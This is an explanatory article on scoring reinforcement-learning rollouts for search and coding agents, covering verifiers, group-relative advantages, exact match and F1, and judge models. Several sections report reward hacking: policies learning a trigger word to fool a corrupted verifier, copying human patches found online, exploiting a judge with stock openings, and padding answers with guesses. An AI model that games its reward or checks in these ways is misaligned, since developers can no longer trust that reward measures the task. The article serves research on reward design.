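# Reward design for AI agents, with and without reference answers

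## How agents are trained on rewards, and what a reference answer is

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called a reward, and an update to the model makes high-scoring attempts more likely. AI developers use this method to train agents, which are language models that act in several steps and call tools, such as a search engine or a code shell. Reward design means deciding how to score the attempts. Some tasks have a known correct answer, called a reference answer, and a program can compare the agent's answer with it. Many others, including most programming work and long written reports, have no reference answer, so developers have to use a set of tests, a checklist, a second language model that grades the work, or users' reactions instead.

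In a search task, an agent might be asked which river runs through the birthplace of the composer of *The Magic Flute*. The file holds the reference answer, "Salzach", which the agent cannot see. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the agent writes some reasoning and then a search query between two markers. The surrounding software runs the query and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. One query might turn up Mozart, another Salzburg, and a third the river. The loop ends when the agent writes an answer between another pair of markers or reaches its limit on actions.

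A rollout is one complete attempt of this kind, including all its queries, results and final answer. The policy is the model being trained. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from everything that has happened so far to probabilities over the next action. For a language model, the action is mostly the next piece of text. The reward is a number assigned to the rollout, and the verifier is whatever computes it. For the river question, the verifier can be a few lines of code that compare two strings and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer.

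Suppose a user reports that a date library crashes on 29 February. The agent gets the report and a copy of the code, opens some files, runs the program, edits a function and submits its changes, which programmers call a patch. The verifier applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen, and the reward is 1 if they pass. Developers can make such tasks in bulk from public code, using a method that Alibaba's language-model group, the Qwen team, outlines in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). They start with a change that a project on GitHub has already accepted, separate the repair from the tests that came with it, and restore the code to its state before the repair. The task is usable only if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

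### From a reward to a change in the model

The usual training objective has two terms. Training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a task from the training set, y is a rollout that the policy produces on it, r is the reward, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own rollouts, of the logarithm of the policy's probability of producing the rollout divided by the starting model's. If the policy has become ten times as likely to produce its typical rollouts, this average is ln 10, or about 2.3. With β set to 0.01, the penalty is then 0.023, on a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

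The penalty is there because the reward covers only part of what makes a model usable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without the penalty, the policy may drift so far that its outputs become incoherent or irrelevant. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves the penalty out and argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

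Raising the average reward takes more than the rewards themselves. A reward of 1 on a task that the policy nearly always solves is weak evidence that this particular rollout did anything worth reinforcing, whereas a 1 on a task that it nearly always fails is strong evidence. So the update needs a baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets one by training a second network to predict the reward, which, according to Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, often doubles the memory needed. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy attempts the same task several times, and each rollout gets an advantage, which is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

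advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four rollouts on the river question earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. The successful rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. These values follow the formula in Li and colleagues, which computes the standard deviation by dividing by the number of rollouts. Dividing by one less than that number gives +1.5 and −0.5. The update then makes the text in the successful rollout more probable and the text in the others less probable, in proportion to these values. Jin and colleagues exclude the pasted search results from the update because the policy did not write them. All the text the policy wrote in a rollout is weighted by the same value, so a pointless query in the successful rollout is reinforced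 as much as the decisive one.

A rare success gets a larger advantage in a larger group. *DAPO* samples sixteen rollouts per task, and a single success among them gets an advantage of about +3.87.

If all four rollouts earn the same reward, whether all are right or all are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. *DAPO* therefore discards these groups and keeps sampling tasks until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. When its developers added this step to a system that already had their other improvements, the score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50.

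Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect training, so a harsh verifier works as well as a lenient one if both separate better rollouts from worse ones on the same task. A verifier that gives every rollout the same low score stalls training, even if they all deserve it.

### What can be on file

A developer who wants to compute a reward may have any of the following to work from.

- A short string, such as "Salzach". Comparison is nearly free.
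- A list of facts. Where a good answer takes a paragraph, the file can hold the separate short facts it should contain, often called nuggets, and a judge model, meaning a language model in the role of verifier, checks the answer for each.
- A correct end state. In *τ-bench* (2024) an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and the verifier compares the final database with the one that should have resulted. This works because the designers wrote the tasks so that only one outcome is possible, which cost them slow and careful annotation. AppWorld, a set of 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, instead runs tests on the end state, and these look for unintended changes as well as for the intended one, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).
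- A reference patch: the repair that a human programmer made.
- Hidden tests, which run the agent's program and check what it does.
- Nothing. Someone asks for an attractive web page or a long report on a market, and no file says what the right one looks like. A weighted checklist (a rubric), a judge model or the user has to supply the verdict.

Most bug-fixing tasks have a reference patch, but unlike a short string, it is a poor thing to compare an agent's answer with. For example, a function that reports whether a number n is even could use `n % 2 == 0` or `not n & 1`. Both are correct, but they have almost no text in common. A third version, `n % 2 == 1`, differs from the first by a single character and is wrong for every number. If the first version were the reference, a reward for textual similarity would rank the third above the second.

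OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) measured the overlap between generated programs and reference solutions with BLEU, a score from machine translation, and found that programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher than programs that behaved the same. Real repairs vary more than one-line functions do. The Qwen team point out that the same instruction can lead to a proper repair of the root cause or a workaround that only hides the symptom, and both may pass the tests.

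Coding counts as a task without a reference answer even when a human patch is on file, because the developer wants a program that behaves correctly and no file contains every such program. Tests check behaviour only on chosen inputs, so they are a proxy reward, a computable substitute for correctness. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than fifty papers and judged execution to be the most faithful reward for fixing reported issues. They describe one system, SWE-RL, that rewards similarity to the human patch, which avoids running a whole code base for every rollout, but they recommend similarity only as a supplement where tests exist.

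*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, draws the line elsewhere and groups answer keys with test suites as trusted references. But its figures suggest a reason to keep the two apart, since they tend to fail in opposite directions. Programs that match final answers in mathematics are almost always right when they accept an answer (a precision of at least 0.99), but they recognise only 86 to 93% of correct answers. Tests more often let wrong programs through. When researchers expanded the tests of one popular coding benchmark eighty-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19 to 29%. The pattern has exceptions, as tests written by a language model can be so defective that they reject the repair a human wrote.

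### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong result that the verifier accepts. For example, a patch for the date library that treats every fourth year as a leap year will pass if no test covers 1900. A false negative is a correct result that the verifier rejects, such as the answer "Salzach River" when the verifier requires an exact match with "Salzach".

A verifier's error rates are easy to misread. For example, the false-positive rate is the share of *wrong* rollouts that the verifier accepts, not the share of *accepted* rollouts that are wrong, which also depends on how often the policy succeeds.

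Suppose 20% of rollouts actually succeed, and the verifier accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes. Out of 100 rollouts, it accepts 16 of the 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so a third of the 24 rewarded rollouts are wrong. With the same verifier, about 70% of rewarded rollouts would be wrong if the policy succeeded only 5% of the time, and about 11% if it succeeded half the time. A given false-positive rate therefore contaminates the reward more on harder tasks.

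Training can still work when a third of the accepted rollouts are wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses group-relative training with a verifier that errs at random. In its model, whether training helps depends on J, the share of right rollouts accepted minus the share of wrong rollouts accepted, which is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in the example. On average, the advantage of a right rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. With a 20% success rate, this gap is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 for a perfect verifier and 0.7 / 0.427, or about 1.64, for the faulty one. The faulty verifier therefore still pushes the policy in the right direction, at roughly two thirds of the strength. If J is zero the policy drifts, and if J is negative training makes it worse. In the paper's experiments on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards,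 the effect of training reversed at J = 0, as predicted.

On this account, noise changes how fast a policy learns but, in theory and with unlimited training, not where it ends up. With finite training, verifier errors do lower performance, and false positives lower it more than false negatives. In Gupta and Joshi's runs, the policy reached 20.8 with clean rewards. With a verifier at J = 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

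The analysis also assumes that verifier errors are random and don't depend on what the rollout contains. In practice, verifiers make errors in patterns that a policy can learn.

### Reward hacking

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, created such patterns on purpose. They trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, where the true answer is always computable, and corrupted the verifier so that it also accepted any output containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it and then mostly did the sum properly, and accuracy rose for a while before levelling off at 64%. When the word was "python", the models learned to write something that looked like a program followed by an invented output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. A low false-positive rate at the start did not prevent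 this harm, because the rate rises as the policy learns to produce the trigger word. Systematic false negatives did much less harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever format the verifier rejected and ended up with accuracy close to that achieved with a clean verifier.

This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting the gap between what the verifier rewards and what was wanted. There are several more precise definitions, and they disagree on borderline cases. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal one. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In its example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two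 rooms scores 0, although the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, provided that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If policies can also act at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every practical reward is hackable by that standard, so the definition is better for describing what could happen than for predicting what a given training run will do.

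*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts training on a proxy as reward hacking only if the policy ends up with less true reward than a base policy had. The "Certainly" run would not count under this definition because accuracy rose, even though the verifier rewarded wrong answers throughout. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also includes behaviour that merely bypasses the objective. The broader definition seems more useful for agents, because a developer wants to know that the reward has stopped measuring the task even if the model is still somewhat better than before.

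*The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special case of false positives. Ordinary false positives come from gaps in the tests, such as the missing check for 1900, whereas hacking involves active exploitation, as when an agent finds the human repair on the internet and submits it. The copied patch is correct, though, so it counts as a false positive only if the developer wanted the agent to work out the repair itself. Gupta and Joshi similarly argue that whether a right answer reached by faulty steps is a false positive depends on what the reward was supposed to measure.

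False positives do not always lead to hacks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on ordinary weak tests, with no planted trigger, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training. Nearly half of the wrongly given reward went to real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks, but the policies did not learn to seek those bugs out. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical, so it is still fairly unclear how well the conclusion applies to agents with tools.

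### Three qualities of a verifier

Developers deciding which verifier to build need to consider its efficiency and what it measures, as well as its error rates. The Qwen team proposes judging verifiers on three qualities. Scalability is whether the verifier can produce rewards efficiently in the quantities that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the reward reflects. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay reliable on varied and adversarial inputs, and under pressure from a policy that keeps getting stronger.

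They claim that most existing verifiers have only two of three properties, which are scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Tests are scalable and relatively robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Judge models are scalable and faithful, but a policy can exploit them as it gets stronger. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are not enough of them to grade millions of rollouts.

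This is a generalisation from three examples, and the labels are matters of degree. The part about judge models has good support. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi report, a policy was trained against a judge that overrated stock openings, and 94% of its outputs ended up being just the words "Thought Process:". The part about tests depends heavily on the word "relatively", because the Qwen team also caught agents looking up the answer. The string "Salzach" seems to be a counterexample, since comparing an answer with it takes little compute, is hard to fool and captures everything the questioner asked for. The Qwen team could fairly reply that their subject is coding agents, and that the comparison has all three qualities only because somebody chose a question with one short answer.

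Still, the claim is specific enough to check against cases. A verifier would refute the claim if it were practical to run on every rollout, agreed with careful human graders before training, and still agreed with them after the policy had been optimised against it for a long time. Evidence on that last condition is scarce, because almost all the published error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected were measured on a fixed set of outputs, whereas the outputs in training change as the policy does.

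## Short answers: exact match, word overlap and judge models in Search-R1 and its successors

Questions with a short reference answer are the easiest case for reward design. Several groups have trained search agents on much the same questions with different rewards, so we can compare the effects of those rewards. Most started from Search-R1, which uses the search loop shown in the river example.

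Jin and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on two public datasets, Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one page. The search engine covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returned three passages per query. The reward depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the reference, with no separate reward for searching or following the required format. They decided against a learned reward model because large-scale training is sensitive to the form of the reward and such a model adds computation and complexity.

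This was enough to teach a model to search. Across seven question sets, five of them not used in training, the best 7B model had an average exact-match score of 0.431. An untrained model given search results along with the question scored 0.304, and a model trained in a similar way but without a search engine scored 0.276. The number of searches per question rose during training, although the model was not directly rewarded for searching. But a model trained to write two-word answers does poorly on long reports.

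### Exact match and token F1

The program normalises the answer and the references before comparing them, typically by putting them in lower case and removing punctuation. Exact match is 1 if the normalised answer is identical to any normalised reference, and 0 otherwise.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let G be the set of words in the agent's answer, T the set of words in the reference, and C the words that appear in both. Precision is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, P = |C| / |G|, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, R = |C| / |T|. Then

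F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "Barack Obama". The answer "President Barack Obama" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8. The wrong answer "Michelle Obama" has a precision and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.5. Exact match scores both answers 0, whereas F1 scores the correct answer higher but still gives the wrong one half credit.

The harm from giving wrong answers partial credit depends on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose the reference answer is "Barack Obama" and four rollouts answer "President Barack Obama", "Michelle Obama", "Michelle Obama" and "George Bush". Under exact match they all score 0 and the policy learns nothing. Under F1 they score 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.45, and the advantages are about +1.22, +0.17, +0.17 and −1.57. The update favours the right answer, but it also makes "Michelle Obama" slightly more likely. If the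 last rollout had answered "Barack Obama", the mean would have been 0.7 and each "Michelle Obama" would have had an advantage of about −0.94. So partial credit for wrong answers is mostly a problem on questions that the policy rarely gets right.

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares F1 with a judge model's verdicts on 1,176 answers and gives real examples of F1 mis-scoring answers. A birthday of 3 June 1943 scored 0.67 against a reference of 2 June 1943. In a topology question, the integers modulo 2 scored 1.0 against the even integers because the two are written with the same symbols. Correct answers sometimes scored 0, such as "Second" against "2" and "Trojans" against "the Trojan side". "56,000" also scored 0 against "56000", although removing the punctuation should make them identical. Presumably the code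 handled the comma in some other way.

Exact match produces all of these false negatives and more. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of how many. It used a judge model to grade a released Search-R1 model on questions from the same seven sets, and the average score was 52.6%, compared with the 43.1% that Jin and colleagues reported using exact match. The comparison is imperfect, because Zhang and colleagues used samples of most of the sets and retrieved five passages per query, but it suggests that exact match rejects many correct answers.

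### Search-R1++ and the collapse of the F1 reward

Many later systems replaced exact match with F1 because partial credit seemed likely to give the policy more to learn from. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* by rebuilding Search-R1 with the original questions and search engine, then varying the prompt, the reward and the update algorithm separately. Their copy of the original scored 0.403, somewhat below the published figure.

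Search-R1's prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning before every action. In the rebuilt version, the policy eventually began to produce more and more reasoning markers with little or nothing in them, until training broke down. A shorter prompt that lets the model search or answer directly raised the 7B score to 0.422. The later reward comparison kept this prompt, and PPO was used throughout.

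The F1 reward did worse than exact match, even when F1 was the measure. The 7B model trained on F1 averaged 0.391 by exact match and 0.471 by F1, against 0.422 and 0.496 for the model trained on exact match. The F1-trained model's answers were about 18% longer on average during the early, stable part of training, which makes sense because F1 gives partial credit to answers with extra words.

The larger problem was that training collapsed. Xu and colleagues split the score into the share of questions the policy answered and its accuracy on those. When the score fell sharply, the policy was answering fewer questions, but its accuracy on the ones it answered stayed fairly steady. Their explanation is that a missing answer earns zero, the same as a wrong one, so the policy loses nothing by not answering and avoids the harder task of reasoning.

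The tie at zero between missing and wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, because it also occurs under exact match. Under F1 a wrong answer often earns something, so a policy trained on F1 has, if anything, more reason to answer. The tie explains why the reward didn't correct the policy once it had begun to withhold answers, but not why this happened under F1 while the exact-match run stayed stable. Xu and colleagues also show refusals from late in a run that used exact match and the longer prompt, so refusals can occur without F1.

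Their repair adds two penalties:

reward = F1 − 0.1 · [no search] − 0.1 · [no answer]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A rollout that searches and then gives a completely wrong answer gets 0, one that searches and gives no answer gets −0.1, and one that does neither gets −0.2. A correct answer from memory gets 0.9. With these penalties, the refusals disappeared and the 7B model reached 0.429 by exact match and 0.525 by F1, both higher than with the exact-match reward. The 3B model improved from 0.297 with the exact-match reward to 0.321, with gains on all seven sets of questions.

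At 7B, the lead of 0.007 in exact-match score is small, and the tables don't report the spread across repeated runs. Xu and colleagues also introduced both penalties together and did not try them with an exact-match reward, so it is unclear whether the partial credit or the penalties produced the improvement over that reward.

Their final system, Search-R1++, combines the short prompt, the penalised F1 reward and REINFORCE, an older and simpler update algorithm. It scores 0.442 at 7B, 0.039 more than their copy of Search-R1. REINFORCE with the short prompt and a plain exact-match reward had already reached 0.437, so the new reward added only 0.005 of that gain. The penalty matters a great deal to anyone who wants to train on F1, but it is much less clear that a developer with a stable exact-match run should switch to penalised F1.

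### The opposite result in a smaller model

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They used GRPO, with five rollouts per question, to train a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MuSiQue, whose questions each need two to four linked facts. They changed only the shape of the reward between conditions and ran each condition with three random seeds.

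The three rewards were exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor. The floor gives 0.1 when the answer shares no word with the reference but the rollout follows the required format. It replaces the F1 score rather than adding to it, so "Michelle Obama" still gets 0.5, while "George Bush" in the required format gets 0.1. This last reward comes from *ReSearch* (2025), which trained models to combine reasoning and search without worked examples.

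The table gives average exact-match scores. For the 0.8B model, each score is the mean over three seeds, using each seed's best checkpoint in the first 180 training steps. The last row combines two slightly different rewards, the penalties of Xu and colleagues and the floor.

| Reward in training | Xu and colleagues, 7B | Xu and colleagues, 3B | Jayadas and colleagues, 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.297 | 0.271 |
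| F1 | 0.391 | 0.288 | 0.305 |
| F1 with an incentive to answer | 0.429 | 0.321 | 0.307 |

All three rewards raised the small model's score far above its untrained 0.092. Exact match came last with every seed, even though the models were scored by exact match. If the rewards made no difference, the probability that a reward named in advance would come last with all three seeds is 1/27, or about 4%, and the probability that any one of the three would is 3/27, or 11%, so the result is only suggestive. Exact match may also just be slower to train. With one seed, the exact-match run rose from 0.249 at 180 steps to 0.318 at the end of a longer run, slightly above the run with the floor.

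Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the group-relative update is responsible. At the start of training, only about 4.5% of rollouts matched the reference exactly. If every question were equally hard, 79% of five-rollout groups (0.955⁵) would contain no exact match, and the true share must be higher because questions differ in difficulty. Under exact match, the policy learns nothing from these groups, whereas F1 separates many of the same rollouts by their partial overlap with the reference. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not record how much rewards varied within groups. They also note that larger groups might solve the problem without changing the reward. With sixteen rollouts per question, the same calculation gives 48%.

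The two studies contradict each other on plain F1. Xu and colleagues found it the worst reward, while Jayadas and colleagues found it about as good as any, and the small model showed no sign of the collapse despite having no protection against it. The studies differ in model, training questions and algorithm. The algorithm may matter because PPO takes its baseline from a separate network and so does not lose the signal when a whole group fails. But Jayadas and colleagues say the cause of the collapse is still an open question, and neither study could settle it. Exact match does not always suffer under group-relative training, either. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, used it with 7B and 8B models. In three of five settings, it beat three methods that also give credit for individual searches.

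The two studies rank the rewards differently, but in both, the losing policy lost mainly because it failed to give answers. On the multi-step questions, 22.8% of the small model's rollouts ended without an answer after exact-match training, compared with 12.7% after F1 training and 5.0% with the floor. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, where all three policies did best, the exact-match policy was the most accurate. Xu and colleagues blamed their F1 collapse on a tie at zero, but that explanation fits the exact-match result here better. Under exact match, a rollout that runs out of room and one that finishes with a wrong answer both score 0, so the policy has little incentive to finish.

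The floor and the no-answer penalty are also nearly equivalent. GRPO depends only on reward differences within a group, and both methods score a completely wrong answer 0.1 higher than no answer.

### Paying for the right format

The floor is an example of a format reward, which gives a model a little credit for correctly formatted output, whatever its content. Jin and colleagues left format rewards out because their models already followed the format. Wan and colleagues gave a 7B agent a small reward for ending a rollout with a wrong answer rather than no answer, and saw almost no effect. In one seed of the small-model study, the floor raised the share of valid answers from 89.3% to 98.2%, but the exact-match score was only 0.9 points higher than with plain F1, which is within the noise.

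*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a format reward that did harm. Amazon trained a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time, in eight stages, including one for search. An early version of the search reward gave a bonus for putting the final answer in a box. The policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without using its tools, so the researchers removed the bonus.

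These results are compatible if a format reward helps only while the policy often fails to finish. On questions where searching usually fails, the small, certain reward for a well-formatted guess starts to compete with the large, uncertain reward for a correct answer.

Format rewards also make training curves misleading. With one seed, the small model's run with the floor had the highest training reward of the three (0.358) but the lowest rate of exact matches in training (20.5%), because the floor rewarded well-formed wrong answers. Developers comparing rewards therefore need a common measure independent of them all.

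### Judge models with a reference to compare against

A judge model can receive the question, the agent's answer and the reference answer, and decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. It should accept "President Barack Obama" and "Trojans", and reject "Michelle Obama" and a birthday that is off by a day.

Wan and colleagues trained a 7B agent on the live web, first with F1 as the reward and then with verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model. They repeated each experiment three times, and the judge's verdicts produced a much better agent. Their best agent answered 71.1% of the test questions correctly, against 61.4% for the version trained on F1. That gain also reflects a different update algorithm, cleaner training questions and a more forgiving way of handling errors at test time.

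The final grader, Gemini-2.5-Flash, was a stronger model related to the training judge, so the agent may have scored well by learning to produce answers that such models rate highly. Two checks make this less likely. The researchers reviewed 100 of Gemini-2.5-Flash's verdicts by hand and largely agreed with them, and training with an OpenAI model as the judge gave similar results.

They also had both Gemini models grade the same 1,176 answers. The models agreed on 97.62% of them, and the researchers checked the 28 disagreements by hand. The cheap judge was wrong in 15 and the stronger one in 13. Of the cheap judge's 15 mistakes, 11 were too strict and 4 too lenient, which is preferable because false positives do more damage in training. The count excludes mistakes that both models made and, like most published error rates, comes from a fixed set of answers.

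Using a judge model adds a modest amount of computation to training. The Rufus-Air search stage sampled sixteen rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step, so the judge graded 512 answers per step and about 20,000 over the 40 steps. To limit the computation, Chang and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the training judge and kept a stronger one for evaluation. Grading probably still takes little computation compared with the rollouts, each of which could involve up to 100 tool calls.

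Noise is a bigger concern for them. Their judge gives scores between 0 and 1, so an answer with three of four list items right can earn partial credit, but it sometimes scores the same answer differently. GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap between rewards. If one of sixteen rollouts scores 1 and the rest score 0, its advantage is +3.75 (using the sample standard deviation). If that rollout scores only 0.1, perhaps for an answer that deserved 0, its advantage is still +3.75.

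Chang and colleagues therefore subtract the mean and skip the division, which makes the two advantages 0.94 and 0.09. In two runs that differed only in this step, the run without the division was ahead each time the researchers tested both on held-out questions. Its scores ranged from 55.8 to 64.8, while those of the run with the division lay between 49.7 and 58.7. Wan and colleagues saw no clear benefit from a similar change, possibly because their graders only marked answers right or wrong, which left no small reward gaps for the division to magnify.

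### Wrong references and remembered answers

A judge that compares answers with a reference can misgrade them when the reference is wrong. Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model audit the questions used to train Search-R1, and it flagged 20.64% of them as defective. The largest group, 12.75% of all questions, had answers that change over time, such as the rank of India's economy. Another 4.71% were unclear, and 2.82% had a wrong reference answer. For example, the reference answer for the name of the monkey in *The Lion King* is "Kwaheri", so an agent that correctly answers "Rafiki" gets no reward under exact match, F1 or a judge that follows the reference.

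The exact share of bad questions is uncertain because the auditors were language models with their own criteria. Wan and colleagues used a Google model to clean a partly overlapping collection and discarded 62% of it. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing a fictional world, with about 3,600 documents and 41,000 questions whose answers are correct by construction, for about $50. They blame bad references for a collapse after about 160 steps in Search-R1's published training logs. They may be right, but Xu and colleagues found collapses on the same questions that appeared to have other causes, and nobody has isolated the effect of the bad references.

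An agent can also earn the reward without doing what the developer wanted to teach. Zhao and colleagues found that 3,321 of 9,000 training questions lacked supporting documents in the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The policy trained on exact match still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory in most cases. For 831, every rollout was right, so the advantages were zero. The other 866, nearly a tenth of the training set, produced updates that probably reinforced recall or lucky guesses. When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents, scores rose by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training methods they were comparing.

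Before training, Chang and colleagues filtered the questions in two steps to try to exclude those the model could answer from memory. They first ran the model eight times on each question with its tools switched off, and dropped every question it got right at least once, about a quarter of the total. They then kept only the questions it solved one to three times in eight with its tools, which left about 2,200 of the original 36,614.

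The other safeguard is in the reward, which can be positive only if the rollout gives a final answer and at least two of its tool calls succeeded. The judge's score is then reduced by up to half, depending on the share of tool calls that were malformed. A rollout that uses up its budget without answering gets −0.1.

The condition checks that two calls ran, not that the answer depended on what they returned. A policy that remembers the answer can make two pointless searches and get the full reward. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and look for it by reading rollouts, but the reward doesn't prevent it. The filter helps, but a model that recalls an answer one time in twenty would still fail to produce it in all eight attempts about 66% of the time, and training could then make the recall more frequent. Another drawback of the condition is that a rollout that finds the answer with one well-chosen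 search gets no reward.

A guess without tools earns 0, which is still 0.1 more than a long search that runs out of budget. Searching is worthwhile because the policy could already solve each of the chosen questions some of the time.

In practice, the policy's searches seem to have been more than perfunctory. The typical high-scoring rollout made about 25 tool calls, and the search stage raised scores by 3.0 points on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, and by 5.4 and 3.4 points on two other benchmarks. These tests used a different search engine and a stronger judge than training did, so the gains are unlikely to come from quirks of the training search engine or judge.

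## Scoring an answer fact by fact: KARL

A doctor who asks what can fracture bones in both hands without an injury wants a list of causes with some explanation. Two good answers may share few words, so exact match and token F1 are of little use. A single right-or-wrong verdict doesn't distinguish an answer with four of the causes from one with eight. A finer method counts how many of the reference answer's separate facts, called nuggets, appear in the agent's answer. In March 2026, the data and AI software company Databricks described a search agent it had trained on this kind of score.

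### Where nuggets come from

The method is much older than language-model agents. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which research groups submitted eight sets of answers to 25 questions such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?". For each question, a human assessor read all the answers, along with a definition by the question's author, and drew up a list of nuggets. A nugget was any fact that the assessor could judge to be either present in an answer or absent from it. The assessor then marked as vital the nuggets that a good definition has to include. Two assessors did this independently for every question, and their scores ranked the eight sets in the same order, except for one nearly tied pair.

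NIST also runs TREC, a long series of public evaluations of search systems. According to NIST's *Overview*, definition questions were one of three question types in the main question-answering task of TREC 2003.

In general form, the score is the weighted share of nuggets that the answer supports:

score = Σ wᵢ sᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of nugget i, and sᵢ is the degree to which the answer supports it, from 0 to 1. In the 2003 version, vital nuggets weighed 1, the others weighed 0, and s was always 0 or 1. The score measures recall, like the recall in token F1, but it counts facts instead of words. A nugget list is a rubric in which every criterion is a fact.

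On questions with only one or two vital nuggets, the all-or-nothing weights gave a system zero if it missed them, whatever else it had found. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, found that the median score of all submitted systems was zero on 41 of the 64 questions in 2004. They asked nine more people to sort the nuggets into vital and merely useful, and made each weight proportional to the number of people who had called the nugget vital. With enough assessors, the number of questions with a median of zero fell from 41 to 23. The following year, TREC itself had several assessors judge the importance of nuggets (Dang, 2006). Zeros do more harm in group-relative training than in a contest, because a group of answers that all score zero provides no training signal.

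### A worked example

Suppose the question is "What is the Rosetta Stone?" and the file holds five nuggets. Vital nuggets weigh 1, useful ones weigh 0.5, and partial support earns half credit. The agent answers:

"The Rosetta Stone carries the same decree in three scripts and let scholars decipher hieroglyphs. It was found in Egypt and is now in the British Museum."

| Nugget | Weight | Support | Credit |
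|---|---|---|---|
| Bears one decree in three scripts | 1 | full | 1 |
| Key to deciphering hieroglyphs | 1 | full | 1 |
| Found in Egypt in 1799 | 1 | partial (no year) | 0.5 |
| Held in the British Museum | 0.5 | full | 0.5 |
| Made of granodiorite | 0.5 | none | 0 |

The credits add up to 3 and the weights to 4, so the score is 0.75. Under the 2003 rule, the answer would get 2/3, because only the three vital nuggets count and the third is incomplete. With equal weights and no partial credit, it would get 3/5.

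### Padding

Suppose the answer also says that Napoleon's soldiers carved the stone as a joke and that it weighs ninety tonnes. Both claims are false, but the score is still 0.75 because it counts only the facts on the list. Listing guesses can even raise the score. If the agent adds that the stone is made "of basalt, limestone or granodiorite", a lenient judge will credit the fifth nugget and the score becomes 0.875. Training on recall alone therefore favours answers that include everything the agent found, plus a few guesses.

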